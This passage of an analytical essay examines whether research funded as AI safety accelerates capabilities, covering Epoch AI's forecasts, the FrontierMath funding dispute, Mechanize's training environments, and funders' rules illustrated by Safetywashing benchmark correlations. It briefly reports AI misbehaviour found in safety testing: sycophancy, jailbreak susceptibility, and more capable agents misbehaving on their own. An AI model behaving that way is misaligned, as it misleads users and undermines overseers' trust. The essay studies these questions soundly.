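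The uses of Epoch AI's research by governments and safety researchers are the easiest to trace. Sevilla co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) on how to apply the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues also proposed regular reviews to keep the threshold up to date. The JRC (2025) says that the expert project behind the study informed the Commission's official guidelines for developers. Outside government, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* relies on Epoch AI's compute estimates for its 60-fold figure. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, the forecaster Eli Lifland draws on Epoch AI's work for an estimate of about 6.3-fold a year.

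Epoch AI lists its clients but rarely says what they did with its research. Sequoia, the investment firm that later recommended betting on METR's trend, paid in 2025 for research on how reinforcement learning scales. The hedge fund Bridgewater bought consultations. Anthropic has built an internal version of Epoch AI's index and added many tests of its own. These clients presumably expected to make better decisions, but no public record connects a particular investment or training run to Epoch AI's figures.

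Epoch AI's work may still have influenced investors, who have good reason to keep their analysis private, whereas governments publish their guidelines. Leading developers know their own compute and methods far better than Epoch AI does, so they learn mostly about their rivals from its figures. In late 2025, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the paper's scale, or about four months of progress. A lead that small could tempt a company to cut corners, but as with METR's tests, rivals learn little from the index that they couldn't find out for themselves.

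The evidence supports a modest benefit to governance. Guidelines that help a regulator apply a threshold are a real result, but the threshold was already out of date when enforcement began, and nobody has shown that Epoch AI's figures led a developer to take an extra precaution. The effect on investment is still mostly unknown.

Epoch AI also has a financial interest in the industry, because it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It argues that these stocks would do well if AI advanced quickly, which is when its work would matter most. The hedge is reasonable, but it means that Epoch gains if investors believe scaling can continue, a question on which it gives advice.

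### The FrontierMath dispute

A developer can use a benchmark much more directly than a trend line. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. It kept the problems private, and many people assumed that no AI company could see them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%, while earlier models had scored about 2%. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but didn't say who owned the problems or could see the answers.

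In January 2025, the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* objected that Epoch AI hadn't told the contributors about the funding. The writer believed that even some of the FrontierMath paper's named authors hadn't known. The writer had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers and used them for validation, which usually means checking a model's progress during development.

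Epoch AI set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising, for which OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

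Epoch had also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role publicly. But the contract had allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admitted that it should have done so systematically. Sevilla later wrote that it had mistakenly told only the contributors who asked. A mathematician who worried about AI might have refused to write problems for OpenAI, but couldn't make that choice without knowing who the client was.

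FrontierMath's three hundred problems are too few to teach a model much mathematics. They are more useful for showing which changes in training help with hard reasoning, and a company can use them that way without training on them. OpenAI could probably have hired other mathematicians to write similar problems, so FrontierMath likely sped up AI progress only slightly. The damage to trust was clearer, as Sevilla acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath scores.

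Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part, and to name the funders whenever it released a benchmark. It also committed to keeping ownership of future benchmarks and giving AI companies equal access, either by publishing the problems or by charging any company a fee. These changes let contributors make an informed choice and allow fairer comparisons between companies. They don't reduce the risk of speeding up AI, and equal access could increase it, because every developer would then have the same tool that OpenAI had.

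## The founding of Mechanize by Epoch AI staff

Three months after the argument over FrontierMath, Epoch AI drew criticism from the AI safety community again. On April 17, 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, who had co-founded the institute, announced a start-up called Mechanize with two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. A fourth Epoch employee went with them. The company would build simulated workplaces and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) called the potential market "absurdly large" because workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

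Unlike Timaeus and ARC Evals, which had treated any speed-up of AI as a downside to keep small, Mechanize's founders wanted to speed AI up. Besiroglu told the New York Times that they aimed for a fully automated economy and wanted to "make that happen as fast as possible" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible'*).

### How a simulated workplace trains a model

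Mechanize sells reinforcement learning environments to AI companies, which use them to train models. It doesn't train models itself. According to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026), each environment consists of a prompt that sets the task, a working codebase, and a grader that checks whether the AI agent succeeded.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug, and two of them pass the grader's tests. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. One common training method gives attempt $i$ a weight equal to its reward minus the average:

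$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

The two successes get a weight of +0.75 and the six failures get −0.25. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. AI companies therefore need tasks that their newest model can do only some of the time, and new ones whenever the model improves.

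The grader is the hard part to build, because a program can easily check whether code runs but has more trouble checking whether another engineer could maintain it a year later. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* points out that without such checks, nobody can tell whether an AI could work as an independent engineer or would only save human engineers some time. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* adds that existing environments lacked internet access, realistic software and other agents to work with.

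Mechanize expected a shortage of good environments to hold back reinforcement learning, and its immediate goal was to remove that obstacle. For pretraining, developers can use text that people have already put on the internet. Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* proposes using existing software in a similar way for reinforcement learning. In this method, called replication training, a model has to reproduce a program, and the original serves as the standard. The company also argued that since compute makes up most of the cost of training, developers could raise their spending on reinforcement learning to the level of pretraining without adding much to the total cost. To do so, they would need far more tasks that a computer can score.

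In May 2026, Mechanize released a test that follows this idea. According to the Chinese news report *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (凤凰网, 2026), a coding agent has 24 hours to write from scratch a Game Boy Advance emulator, a program that runs games made for Nintendo's old handheld console.

### From start-up to Google

In April 2026 Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. Its investors included Nat Friedman, a former head of the code-hosting site GitHub, and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe. By August it had about 35 employees. It says its customers are the leading AI labs but doesn't name them. It was still working on software engineering, though it hoped to automate all valuable work eventually. This is consistent with the view of New York Times reporter Kevin Roose that the method might not work for jobs where success is harder to measure.

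That August, Business Insider reported that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, three times the April valuation. Under the deal, Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff and get a non-exclusive licence to its technology. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) explains that many people considered Google's coding agents worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

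Google had completed the deal by September, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting. Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than ten engineers reportedly moved there too. They work mainly on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final adjustments to a model. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive. The final price is unclear.

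When Mechanize launched, one forum commenter found it strange that anyone worried about it, because start-ups with huge ambitions usually fail. Google's interest shows that Mechanize had something a leading developer wanted badly, but the price is a poor measure of how much the company sped up AI. Google was paying to catch up with its competitors, which brings the first dangerous system closer only if Google then overtakes the leaders or they speed up in response. Other firms could also have built environments if Mechanize hadn't, and only Mechanize's customers know how much better its products were.

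### The founders' case for speed

Barnett and his co-founders gave their fullest argument six months after the launch, in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They predict that full automation will bring great material wealth and medical cures that could "dramatically extend the lifespans of billions of people alive today". They conclude that people should speed up automation.

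They also doubted the usual arguments that AI might seize control by force, and Barnett had debated them in public for years. Around the launch, Besiroglu and Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, one of their investors, they thought AGI was decades away, and one of them estimated 30 to 40 years.

Their case for speed depends heavily on their doubts about the risk, as a rough calculation shows. About 5 million people die each month. If automation would prevent nearly all of those deaths, bringing it forward by a month would save up to 5 million lives. If losing that month also raised the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point, the figure used in an earlier example, the expected loss would be about 8 million lives. Counting only people alive today, bringing automation forward is worth the risk if each lost month adds less than about 0.06 percentage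 points. The benefit is probably much smaller than 5 million lives, because cures take time to develop and test. Anyone who also cares about future generations will demand a far lower risk.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that full automation will come whatever any one company does. They give examples of inventions that two people made independently at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult each discovered the modern way to smelt aluminium, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. In 1876 the lawyers of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

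They anticipate the objection that countries have held back nuclear power and human cloning, and reply that nuclear power has good substitutes and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because nothing could substitute for them and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread.

These examples support the claim that somebody will automate most work, but they weaken the case for founding Mechanize. If someone else would soon have done the same work, the company brings the benefits forward only slightly. The founders can't claim a large benefit from hurrying and also dismiss the harm because others were about to cause it.

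Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology. Most of their critics think even a temporary delay would be valuable because it would give safety researchers more time. Barnett and colleagues also predict that technologies will arrive in roughly the same order whatever people choose, which would leave little room for differential progress. Drago disagrees in *Technocalvinism*, arguing that people can still speed up some technologies relative to others. The telephone and aluminium examples show that rivals often reach the same invention at about the same time, which doesn't rule out building a safeguard first.

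The founders were less clear about how people would earn a living. Besiroglu told TechCrunch that wages could rise because people would be more valuable in roles "that AI cannot perform". That is hard to reconcile with the October essay's prediction that AI will take over virtually every job. He added that people also have income from rents, dividends and welfare. One critic replied that people whose work is worthless would have little protection if someone stronger wanted their property.

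### What Epoch's director thought

Jaime Sevilla stayed at Epoch AI, but he agreed with the founders about the pace of AI development. In January 2025, during the FrontierMath dispute, he had called slowing it down a mistake. In the days after the Mechanize launch, he wrote that he favoured faster progress overall because people would get the benefits sooner. He wasn't very worried about a violent AI takeover, and worried more that a few people would gain too much power or that people in general would gradually lose their influence.

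Sevilla also said he had a selfish reason. He wanted his family and friends to benefit, and he said that for some of his older relatives it might matter a lot whether rapid growth came in 10 years or 20. Some people on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, where many AI safety researchers and funders talk, objected that someone in his position should weigh everyone's interests equally. Others replied that most people care more about those they love, and that he was really putting people alive today ahead of people not yet born.

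He said he wouldn't wait 100 years to cut the chance that AI turns out badly from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. He would seriously consider waiting if it cut the risk by a factor of 100. He didn't think the world faced such a choice.

We can conclude little about shorter delays from his example. A cut of 14 percentage points over 1,200 months averages only about 0.012 points a month. If each month of preparation cut the risk by a tenth of a point, a ten-year delay would cut it by 12 points, almost as much as the 100-year delay he turned down, and most of his relatives might live to see the result.

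### The objections and the replies

*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu "You are a traitor". Several people on the EA Forum were upset that money meant for AI safety had supported people who now wanted to speed AI up. Open Philanthropy had funded Epoch's research since 2022, and Epoch had also asked for donations on the forum.

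One commenter suggested that Epoch might owe some of its donors a refund. In February 2023, Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025, so it could have spent donations after its leaders' views had diverged from the donors'. But the donors had paid for data and forecasts, which Epoch delivered, and nobody in the discussion identified a promise that Epoch or the founders had broken.

The founders' defenders said Epoch had never called itself a safety organisation, and that it studied what was happening in AI without taking a position. This is mostly right, since its stated aim in 2022 was to improve the governance of AI, which someone can want without expecting a catastrophe. But Epoch had looked for donors and staff on a forum full of people worried about AI, who understandably assumed it shared their concerns. Sevilla said he had helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI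 risk and had become more sceptical as he learned, a change that anyone funding such research has to expect in some researchers.

The defence that the founders had been open about their views is stronger. Barnett was one of the forum's most active writers on AI. One listener to a long recorded debate between him and Erdil thought that, near the end, they were almost laughing at the traditional arguments for AI risk. An Anthropic employee drew a contrast with Anthropic, whose founders had said they wanted to make AI go well, whereas Mechanize made few claims about altruism. Openness means that Mechanize's founders didn't deceive anyone, but it doesn't make their decision a good one. Another commenter argued that a community can welcome people who disagree with it and still condemn them for acting on a risky minority view with too much confidence. This is another case of the unilateralist's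 curse, since three people could start the company no matter how many of their colleagues thought it harmful.

Some critics were more worried about what the founders had learned at Epoch. Dyos reported that one X user told Besiroglu the news seemed like "approximate confirmation that Epoch research was directly feeding into frontier capability work". One EA Forum poster assumed that Mechanize would use tests built at Epoch, and Oliver Habryka wondered whether it would have to pay for them. Neither offered evidence that Mechanize had taken any of Epoch's tests.

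The founders did bring their experience to Mechanize. Erdil and Besiroglu had helped create FrontierMath, which, like a training environment, consists of difficult tasks whose answers a computer can check. All three founders had worked on the 2024 paper that corrected the constants in DeepMind's scaling law. They argue for spending more on reinforcement learning by reasoning about costs and bottlenecks, as Epoch does in its research.

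The last complaint was that Epoch could no longer claim to be neutral. The institute had reposted the announcement and wished the founders well. Besiroglu and Erdil also planned to stay there for "another month or so", so they would be measuring the AI industry while preparing to sell to it. Epoch didn't immediately comment when Dyos asked about the matter.

Sevilla answered that his opinions weren't Epoch's and that its staff disagreed with each other. He pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very rapid progress, relied heavily on Epoch's work even though he disagreed with both. That is decent evidence that Epoch's data are useful to people who don't share his views, but it doesn't rule out a subtler bias, such as in which questions Epoch chooses to study. The month of overlap is harder to defend, though it was short and the founders announced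 it themselves.

### People and papers

Research can speed up AI through its published results, as with the 2020 scaling-laws paper, or through the people it trains. Mechanize is mainly an example of the latter, because there is no sign that it depended on any particular Epoch paper, and any other company could have read the same papers.

Publications and departing staff need different precautions. An organisation can review a paper and decide not to publish it, but it can't stop an employee from leaving. MIRI's secrecy and Resolution's dual-use review would not have prevented the founding of Mechanize. Employees who leave also take things with them that a paper can't contain, such as judgement about which problem to work on next, a reputation that attracts investors, and colleagues who will follow them. Geoffrey Irving brought the case for scaling from OpenAI to DeepMind when he moved in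 2019.

On the other hand, a person can work in only one place at a time, while thousands of engineers can use the same paper. People can also leave for safety work, as Epoch co-founder Marius Hobbhahn did.

Epoch is responsible only for the difference it made to the founders' careers. If Besiroglu and the others would have gone into the AI industry in 2022 without it, Epoch may even have delayed their work on capabilities by three years. If Epoch gave them the skills, the contacts and the idea, then it is responsible for some of whatever speedup Mechanize caused. Sevilla said he had turned down chances to join major AI companies, which suggests that people with this background had other options. This makes it more plausible that the three founders would have joined the industry anyway, but doesn't show that they would have.

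Epoch announced no new rules about where its staff could go after leaving. Sevilla later said that Epoch took no side on the pace of AI, which clarified its position but didn't change it. The affair doesn't seem to have discouraged Epoch's main funder, Coefficient Giving. Almost half of its total funding for Epoch came in October 2026, the month after the news that Google had completed its deal with Mechanize.

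## How funders exclude research that advances capabilities

A funder can't stop the people it supports from leaving to start a company like Mechanize, but it can choose which projects to pay for. Some funders have written rules against spending safety money on research that mainly makes AI more capable. These rules differ enough that a proposal allowed by one funder can be excluded by another.

### The National Science Foundation's 2023 rule

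The clearest rule comes from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds basic research. In February 2023 it announced a programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years for research on the safety of systems that use machine learning, in grants of up to $1.5 million.

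NSF ruled out proposals that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on performance measures, such as accuracy on standard tasks. For example, a self-driving car with better image recognition will hit fewer pedestrians, so anyone who works on image recognition could call it safety research. NSF would reject an image recognition project justified this way, but it could still fund work on helping the car detect objects it can't identify.

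Applicants also had to define the safety property they wanted, precisely and in plain English, and list the conditions under which it would hold. They then had to explain how they would measure it and test it on a real or simulated system. These requirements may have kept out as much ordinary capabilities work as the exclusion did, because a researcher who only wants higher accuracy has no safety property to define.

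The word "primarily" lets through some research that greatly advances capabilities. For example, a training method that made a model much more honest and, as a side effect, much better at science would pass no matter how large the side effect was, because the honesty wouldn't come from the better science. RLHF might well have passed too. An announcement of the programme on an AI safety forum described the clause as excluding research with high capabilities externalities, but the clause excludes less than that.

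### Safety compared with ordinary progress

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* lays out the thinking behind such rules. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that a knowledgeable, quick-witted person isn't necessarily honest or kind, and they expect the same of AI. More intelligence can prevent accidents, but it can also make deliberate harm worse. They therefore want safety researchers to improve safety by more than it would have improved anyway.

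Some funders ask researchers to measure whether a safety method could also raise general capabilities. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those in the training data. Image models that are more accurate on ordinary pictures also tend to be better at this, so a method that improves both in the usual proportion makes a model no safer than ordinary gains in accuracy would have. Other methods improve detection with little change in accuracy.

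Hendrycks and Mazeika give no formula, but one can express the comparison simply. If ordinary models gain $\beta$ points of safety for every point of capability, a method that adds $\Delta s$ points of safety and $\Delta c$ points of capability has a differential effect of

$$\Delta s - \beta \, \Delta c$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.8. A method that adds 2 points of safety and 3 of capability scores $2 - 2.4 = -0.4$, so the model ends up less safe than an ordinary model of the same capability. If the method adds the same 2 points of safety but only 1 of capability, it scores $2 - 0.8 = 1.2$.

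A strict version of the test would have ruled out some research that made models safer. Pretraining, for example, made models more robust as well as more accurate. Hendrycks and Mazeika could reply that safety funders lost nothing by not funding pretraining research, because the rest of the field was going to do it anyway.

Hendrycks and Mazeika disagree with people who say that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study the problems of stronger systems. They think there are plenty of neglected problems to work on already, and that safety researchers can use stronger models once other people have built them. Relying on other people's models works less well if the companies that build them don't let outsiders look inside, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for building its own. Hendrycks and Mazeika also doubt that a well-meaning group could reliably race ahead and stay far in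 front.

### Measuring the overlap

In 2024 Hendrycks and Mazeika joined Richard Ren and nine others to find out which safety tests mostly measure capability. The method in *Safetywashing* has four steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Rescale each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
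2. Find the weighted combination of the tests on which the models differ most. Statisticians call this the first principal component.
3. Use those weights to give each model a single capability score. If $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on test $j$ and $w_j$ is the test's weight, the capability score is $\sum_j w_j B_{ij}$.
4. Rank the models by capability and by their results on a safety test, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

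For 26 chat models, the single capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so a safety test with a correlation that high is hard to distinguish from another capability test. The team called correlations below 0.4 low.

These are some of the results. The team turned every scale round where necessary, so that a higher score always means a safer model.

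| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get round its rules | −0.31 |
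| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety tests correlated highly with models' general capabilities. A team could use a grant to raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model. Safety money is better spent on the problems measured by the tests at the bottom of the table. Those problems got worse as models became more capable, so ordinary progress was unlikely to solve them.

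The choice of metric can matter as much as the topic. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Consider a model that is always 50% sure and right half the time, and another that is always 90% sure and right nine times in ten. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are

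$$0.5 \times 0.5^2 + 0.5 \times 0.5^2 = 0.25 \qquad 0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$$

A model can get a better Brier score by being more accurate, even if it is no better calibrated. Across the language models tested, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20. A funder that wants better calibration should therefore ask applicants which measure they will use.

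The results also raise doubts about the NSF programme's exclusion of research on protecting systems against adversaries, which includes much of the work on jailbreaks. In *Safetywashing*, resistance to jailbreaks is one of the safety properties least correlated with general capability. Scores on older tests of robustness to tricky text were much more strongly correlated with it, at up to 0.82.

### How far the measurements can guide a funder

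With only 26 models, a safety test unrelated to capability would still show a correlation above 0.39 or below −0.39 about one time in 20. The true correlations for discrimination and jailbreaks could therefore be zero. The high correlations are much too large to be chance, but many of the models came from the same few developers, so the sample is less varied than it looks.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small sample can mislead. The study compared tests of AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge when nine models had been tested, but 0.16 with 20 models. Another R-Judge score, which also counts the unsafe records a model catches, had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge.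 A funder could therefore call R-Judge a capability test or a safety test depending on which score it used.

Wang and colleagues also found that a program that always answers "unsafe" beats five of 21 real models on R-Judge's headline score. A low correlation with capability doesn't make a test useful if the test fails to measure safety.

A safety benchmark's correlation with scale can change as models improve. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary by the *Safetywashing* team, acknowledges that TruthfulQA seemed less tied to scale when models were weaker, and predicts that sycophancy may also become more closely tied to it. If it does, companies will reduce sycophancy through ordinary progress, and a funder that prioritized the problem in 2024 will have paid for an improvement that would have happened anyway.

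A more basic limitation is that the correlations compare different models, while a grant usually pays for a method. A method could make a given model more truthful without making it more capable, even though larger models are also more truthful. The team replies that researchers have often agreed to hold the model constant and then stopped doing so. This is a good reason to prefer tests designed to separate truthfulness from capability, but a funder can also make holding the model constant a condition of the grant and check the results.

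The definition of safety also matters. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety tests should assess a model's potential to cause harm. By that standard, GPT-5 might be judged worse than GPT-2 because GPT-5 could help design a weapon, and many safety scores should fall as models get stronger. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 tests, reports early signs of this. In several of the tests, more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own.

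The biggest problem for research on training is that *Safetywashing* didn't cover it. The paper left out interpretability, which had no well-established tests. It also left out tests that only check whether a model has reached a given level of ability. A funder therefore can't look up a correlation for work on singular learning theory or on predicting skills.

### Open Philanthropy's 2025 calls

Two years after the NSF programme, Open Philanthropy ran a larger call for technical AI safety research, with a budget of about $40 million (*Request for Proposals*, 2025). The accompanying guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes 21 research areas in detail but has no general rule against research that advances capabilities.

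One area is the theory of inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution that training tends to find. The guide names SLT in this area and suggests studying how real deep learning differs from SLT's idealised assumptions. Applicants had to avoid assumptions that fail in realistic settings and check their claims against real networks. These conditions are sensible for safety research, but they also favour theories that an engineer could use.

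Another area is entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, where Open Philanthropy preferred those with some chance of matching current language models in compute efficiency, though it would also consider less efficient ones. The preference makes sense if companies won't adopt a safe method that needs ten times as much compute. Hendrycks and Mazeika likewise want researchers to make safety features cheaper. But a new method would speed AI up if it were more efficient than current models rather than just as efficient, and the guide sets no upper limit on efficiency.

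Open Philanthropy welcomed some capability gains in one of its favourite areas, the practical use of interpretability. It wanted better ways to get a model's best performance during tests for dangerous abilities, since a test that underestimates a model is no use as a warning. Researchers might do this by finding and removing "noise" in the model's parameters. The guide notes that strong versions of this technique could work as a "post-training capability augmentation".

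Some of the guide's conditions do resemble the thinking in *Safetywashing*. For research on jailbreaks and accidental misbehaviour, Open Philanthropy asked for cases where a model competently pursues a forbidden goal. It didn't want cases where the model misunderstands or makes things up, because it expected those failures to disappear as models became more capable.

For research on making models reason in plain language, Open Philanthropy asked applicants to go beyond what companies already had commercial reasons to do. This requirement is the closest thing in the guide to a test of whether a grant would make AI advance faster than it otherwise would. But it tests only whether the grant would add anything, and a grant that adds a lot to a neglected kind of reasoning could also add a lot to capabilities.

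Open Philanthropy's related *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations went further into training research. It invited work on how abilities emerge and how they scale with model size, compute and later improvements. It also asked how much developers gain from each extra unit of effort on those improvements. Testers need to know this to judge when a model has become dangerous enough to test again, and a company could use it to plan its spending. However, the call suggested guidance on how to publish results without turning dangerous abilities into targets for developers.

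Open Philanthropy may have needed a written exclusion less than NSF did. NSF invited proposals from a wide range of academics, many of whom could have relabelled ordinary machine learning as safety research. Open Philanthropy listed the topics it wanted, which made relabelling harder, though it was willing to fund some research outside the list. Its staff could also turn down a proposal they thought risky without any rule, and Cotra's 2023 survey shows that they sometimes asked others about the risks. After Open Philanthropy changed its name, it funded Resolution, and the grantee rather than the funder announced a dual-use review.

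### Judgement instead of rules

The Long-Term Future Fund, which began making grants in 2017, relied more on its managers' judgement. They asked whether each grant would improve the long-term future enough to justify spending limited money on it. One manager doubted that any such project could have much more than a 60% or 70% chance of doing good overall, and thought the most obvious way to do harm was to advance capabilities more than safety. Jaan Tallinn, another funder of AI safety work, has said that uncertainty about whether a grant helps or harms keeps coming up in funding debates.

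With that much uncertainty, the size of the possible harm matters a great deal. If a project has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm, its expected value is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. If the harm would be twice as large, the expected value falls to $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$. A manager can consider the size of the harm case by case, while a rule like NSF's applies equally to small and enormous side effects.

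The fund has closed, and EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* directs applicants to a new Transformative AI Fund. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund is starting with about $1 million and a somewhat different scope. Its managers can't copy their predecessors' years of experience in judging doubtful proposals as easily as they can copy a written rule.

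The sources of funding are also changing. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund explains in *Closing the LTFF* that many other organisations now make the kind of grants it made, and that funders are working out how to give away billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. These employees may understand the risks of capabilities research better than most people, but many also own shares that gain value when AI improves.

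Having more funders also gives a rejected project more chances to find support. Open Philanthropy's call listed six other programmes that applicants might try, including ones run by Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute. If each funder decides alone, the unilateralist's curse applies because a project needs only one funder's approval, so a strict rule at one funder may only change who pays for the work.

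### Three invented proposals

Three imaginary applications show how the rules work. One team wants to predict when a model will acquire a skill during training. Another wants to build a more stable optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters) so that fewer training runs fail. A third wants to develop a theory of how models behave out of distribution, meaning in situations unlike those they were trained on.

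| Standard | Predicting a skill | More stable optimiser | Out-of-distribution theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 2023 | Passes if the skill is a clear safety hazard | Probably fails | Passes if the team can test it on a real or simulated system |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Depends on whether it helps developers train models | Probably fails | Too early to measure |
| *Safetywashing* | Not covered | Depends on the safety test | Depends on the safety test |
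| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Fits the call on evaluations | Fits no area unless it helps alignment | Fits the area on inductive biases |

**Predicting when a model will gain a skill** doesn't in itself make the model more accurate, so NSF's exclusion wouldn't apply. The team would still need a precise safety property, such as warning testers before a model can write working malicious software. A general study of when models learn arithmetic and translation, like the one by Liu and colleagues, would be harder to fit into NSF's programme. Either project would qualify under Open Philanthropy's call on evaluations.

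Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether people *can* use a method to raise capabilities, so the team should also try choosing training data with the predictor's help, not just run the predictor on finished training runs. If choosing data this way makes models learn faster, the project has an externality that tests on finished runs alone would miss.

Funders' standards differ most on a proposal to develop a more stable optimiser. The team applying might argue that smoother training makes models more predictable and therefore safer. NSF's reviewers would probably answer that the safety comes from better training in general. The proposal would have a better chance if the team could show that its optimiser made models more robust at the same accuracy.

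That comparison could hide the main effect, though. Suppose the optimiser reaches the same accuracy with 20% less compute. At equal accuracy, the measured change in capability is zero, but developers have gained 1.25 times the effective compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, this is worth

$$365 \times \frac{\ln 1.25}{\ln 15} \approx 30 \text{ days}$$

A funder who uses Hendrycks and Mazeika's test should therefore compare models trained with equal compute. The 20% saving would then appear as higher accuracy, which would count against the proposal. In Open Philanthropy's area for new approaches to alignment, the same saving would count in the proposal's favour if the team could explain how the optimiser helps prevent problems such as deception. Without that explanation, Open Philanthropy would probably have rejected the proposal too, but for being irrelevant to safety rather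 than for speeding up AI.

A theory of out-of-distribution behaviour fits the funders' criteria best overall. NSF listed safe generalisation in unfamiliar settings among the kinds of safety it wanted, and Open Philanthropy asked for theories of why networks generalise well or badly. Neither funder would reject such a theory just because engineers also want models that generalise.

Evidence of an externality would come only later and would depend on how the team tested the theory. ImageNet-A is a collection of natural photographs that image models find hard to classify. In *Safetywashing*, results on ImageNet-A had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to small, deliberate changes to an image had a correlation of −0.42. The same theory could therefore look like capabilities research if the team used it to improve results on ImageNet-A, or like safety research if the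 team used it to improve resistance to deliberate changes.

None of these standards requires an applicant to estimate how soon someone else would have done the work. For the optimiser, that estimate could matter more than anything else in the application. AI companies employ many people to improve training, so someone there may find a similar saving within weeks. The theory is harder to judge because companies have less reason to develop it themselves. That makes the grant more valuable for safety, but any help the theory gives to capabilities could also come years earlier than it otherwise would.
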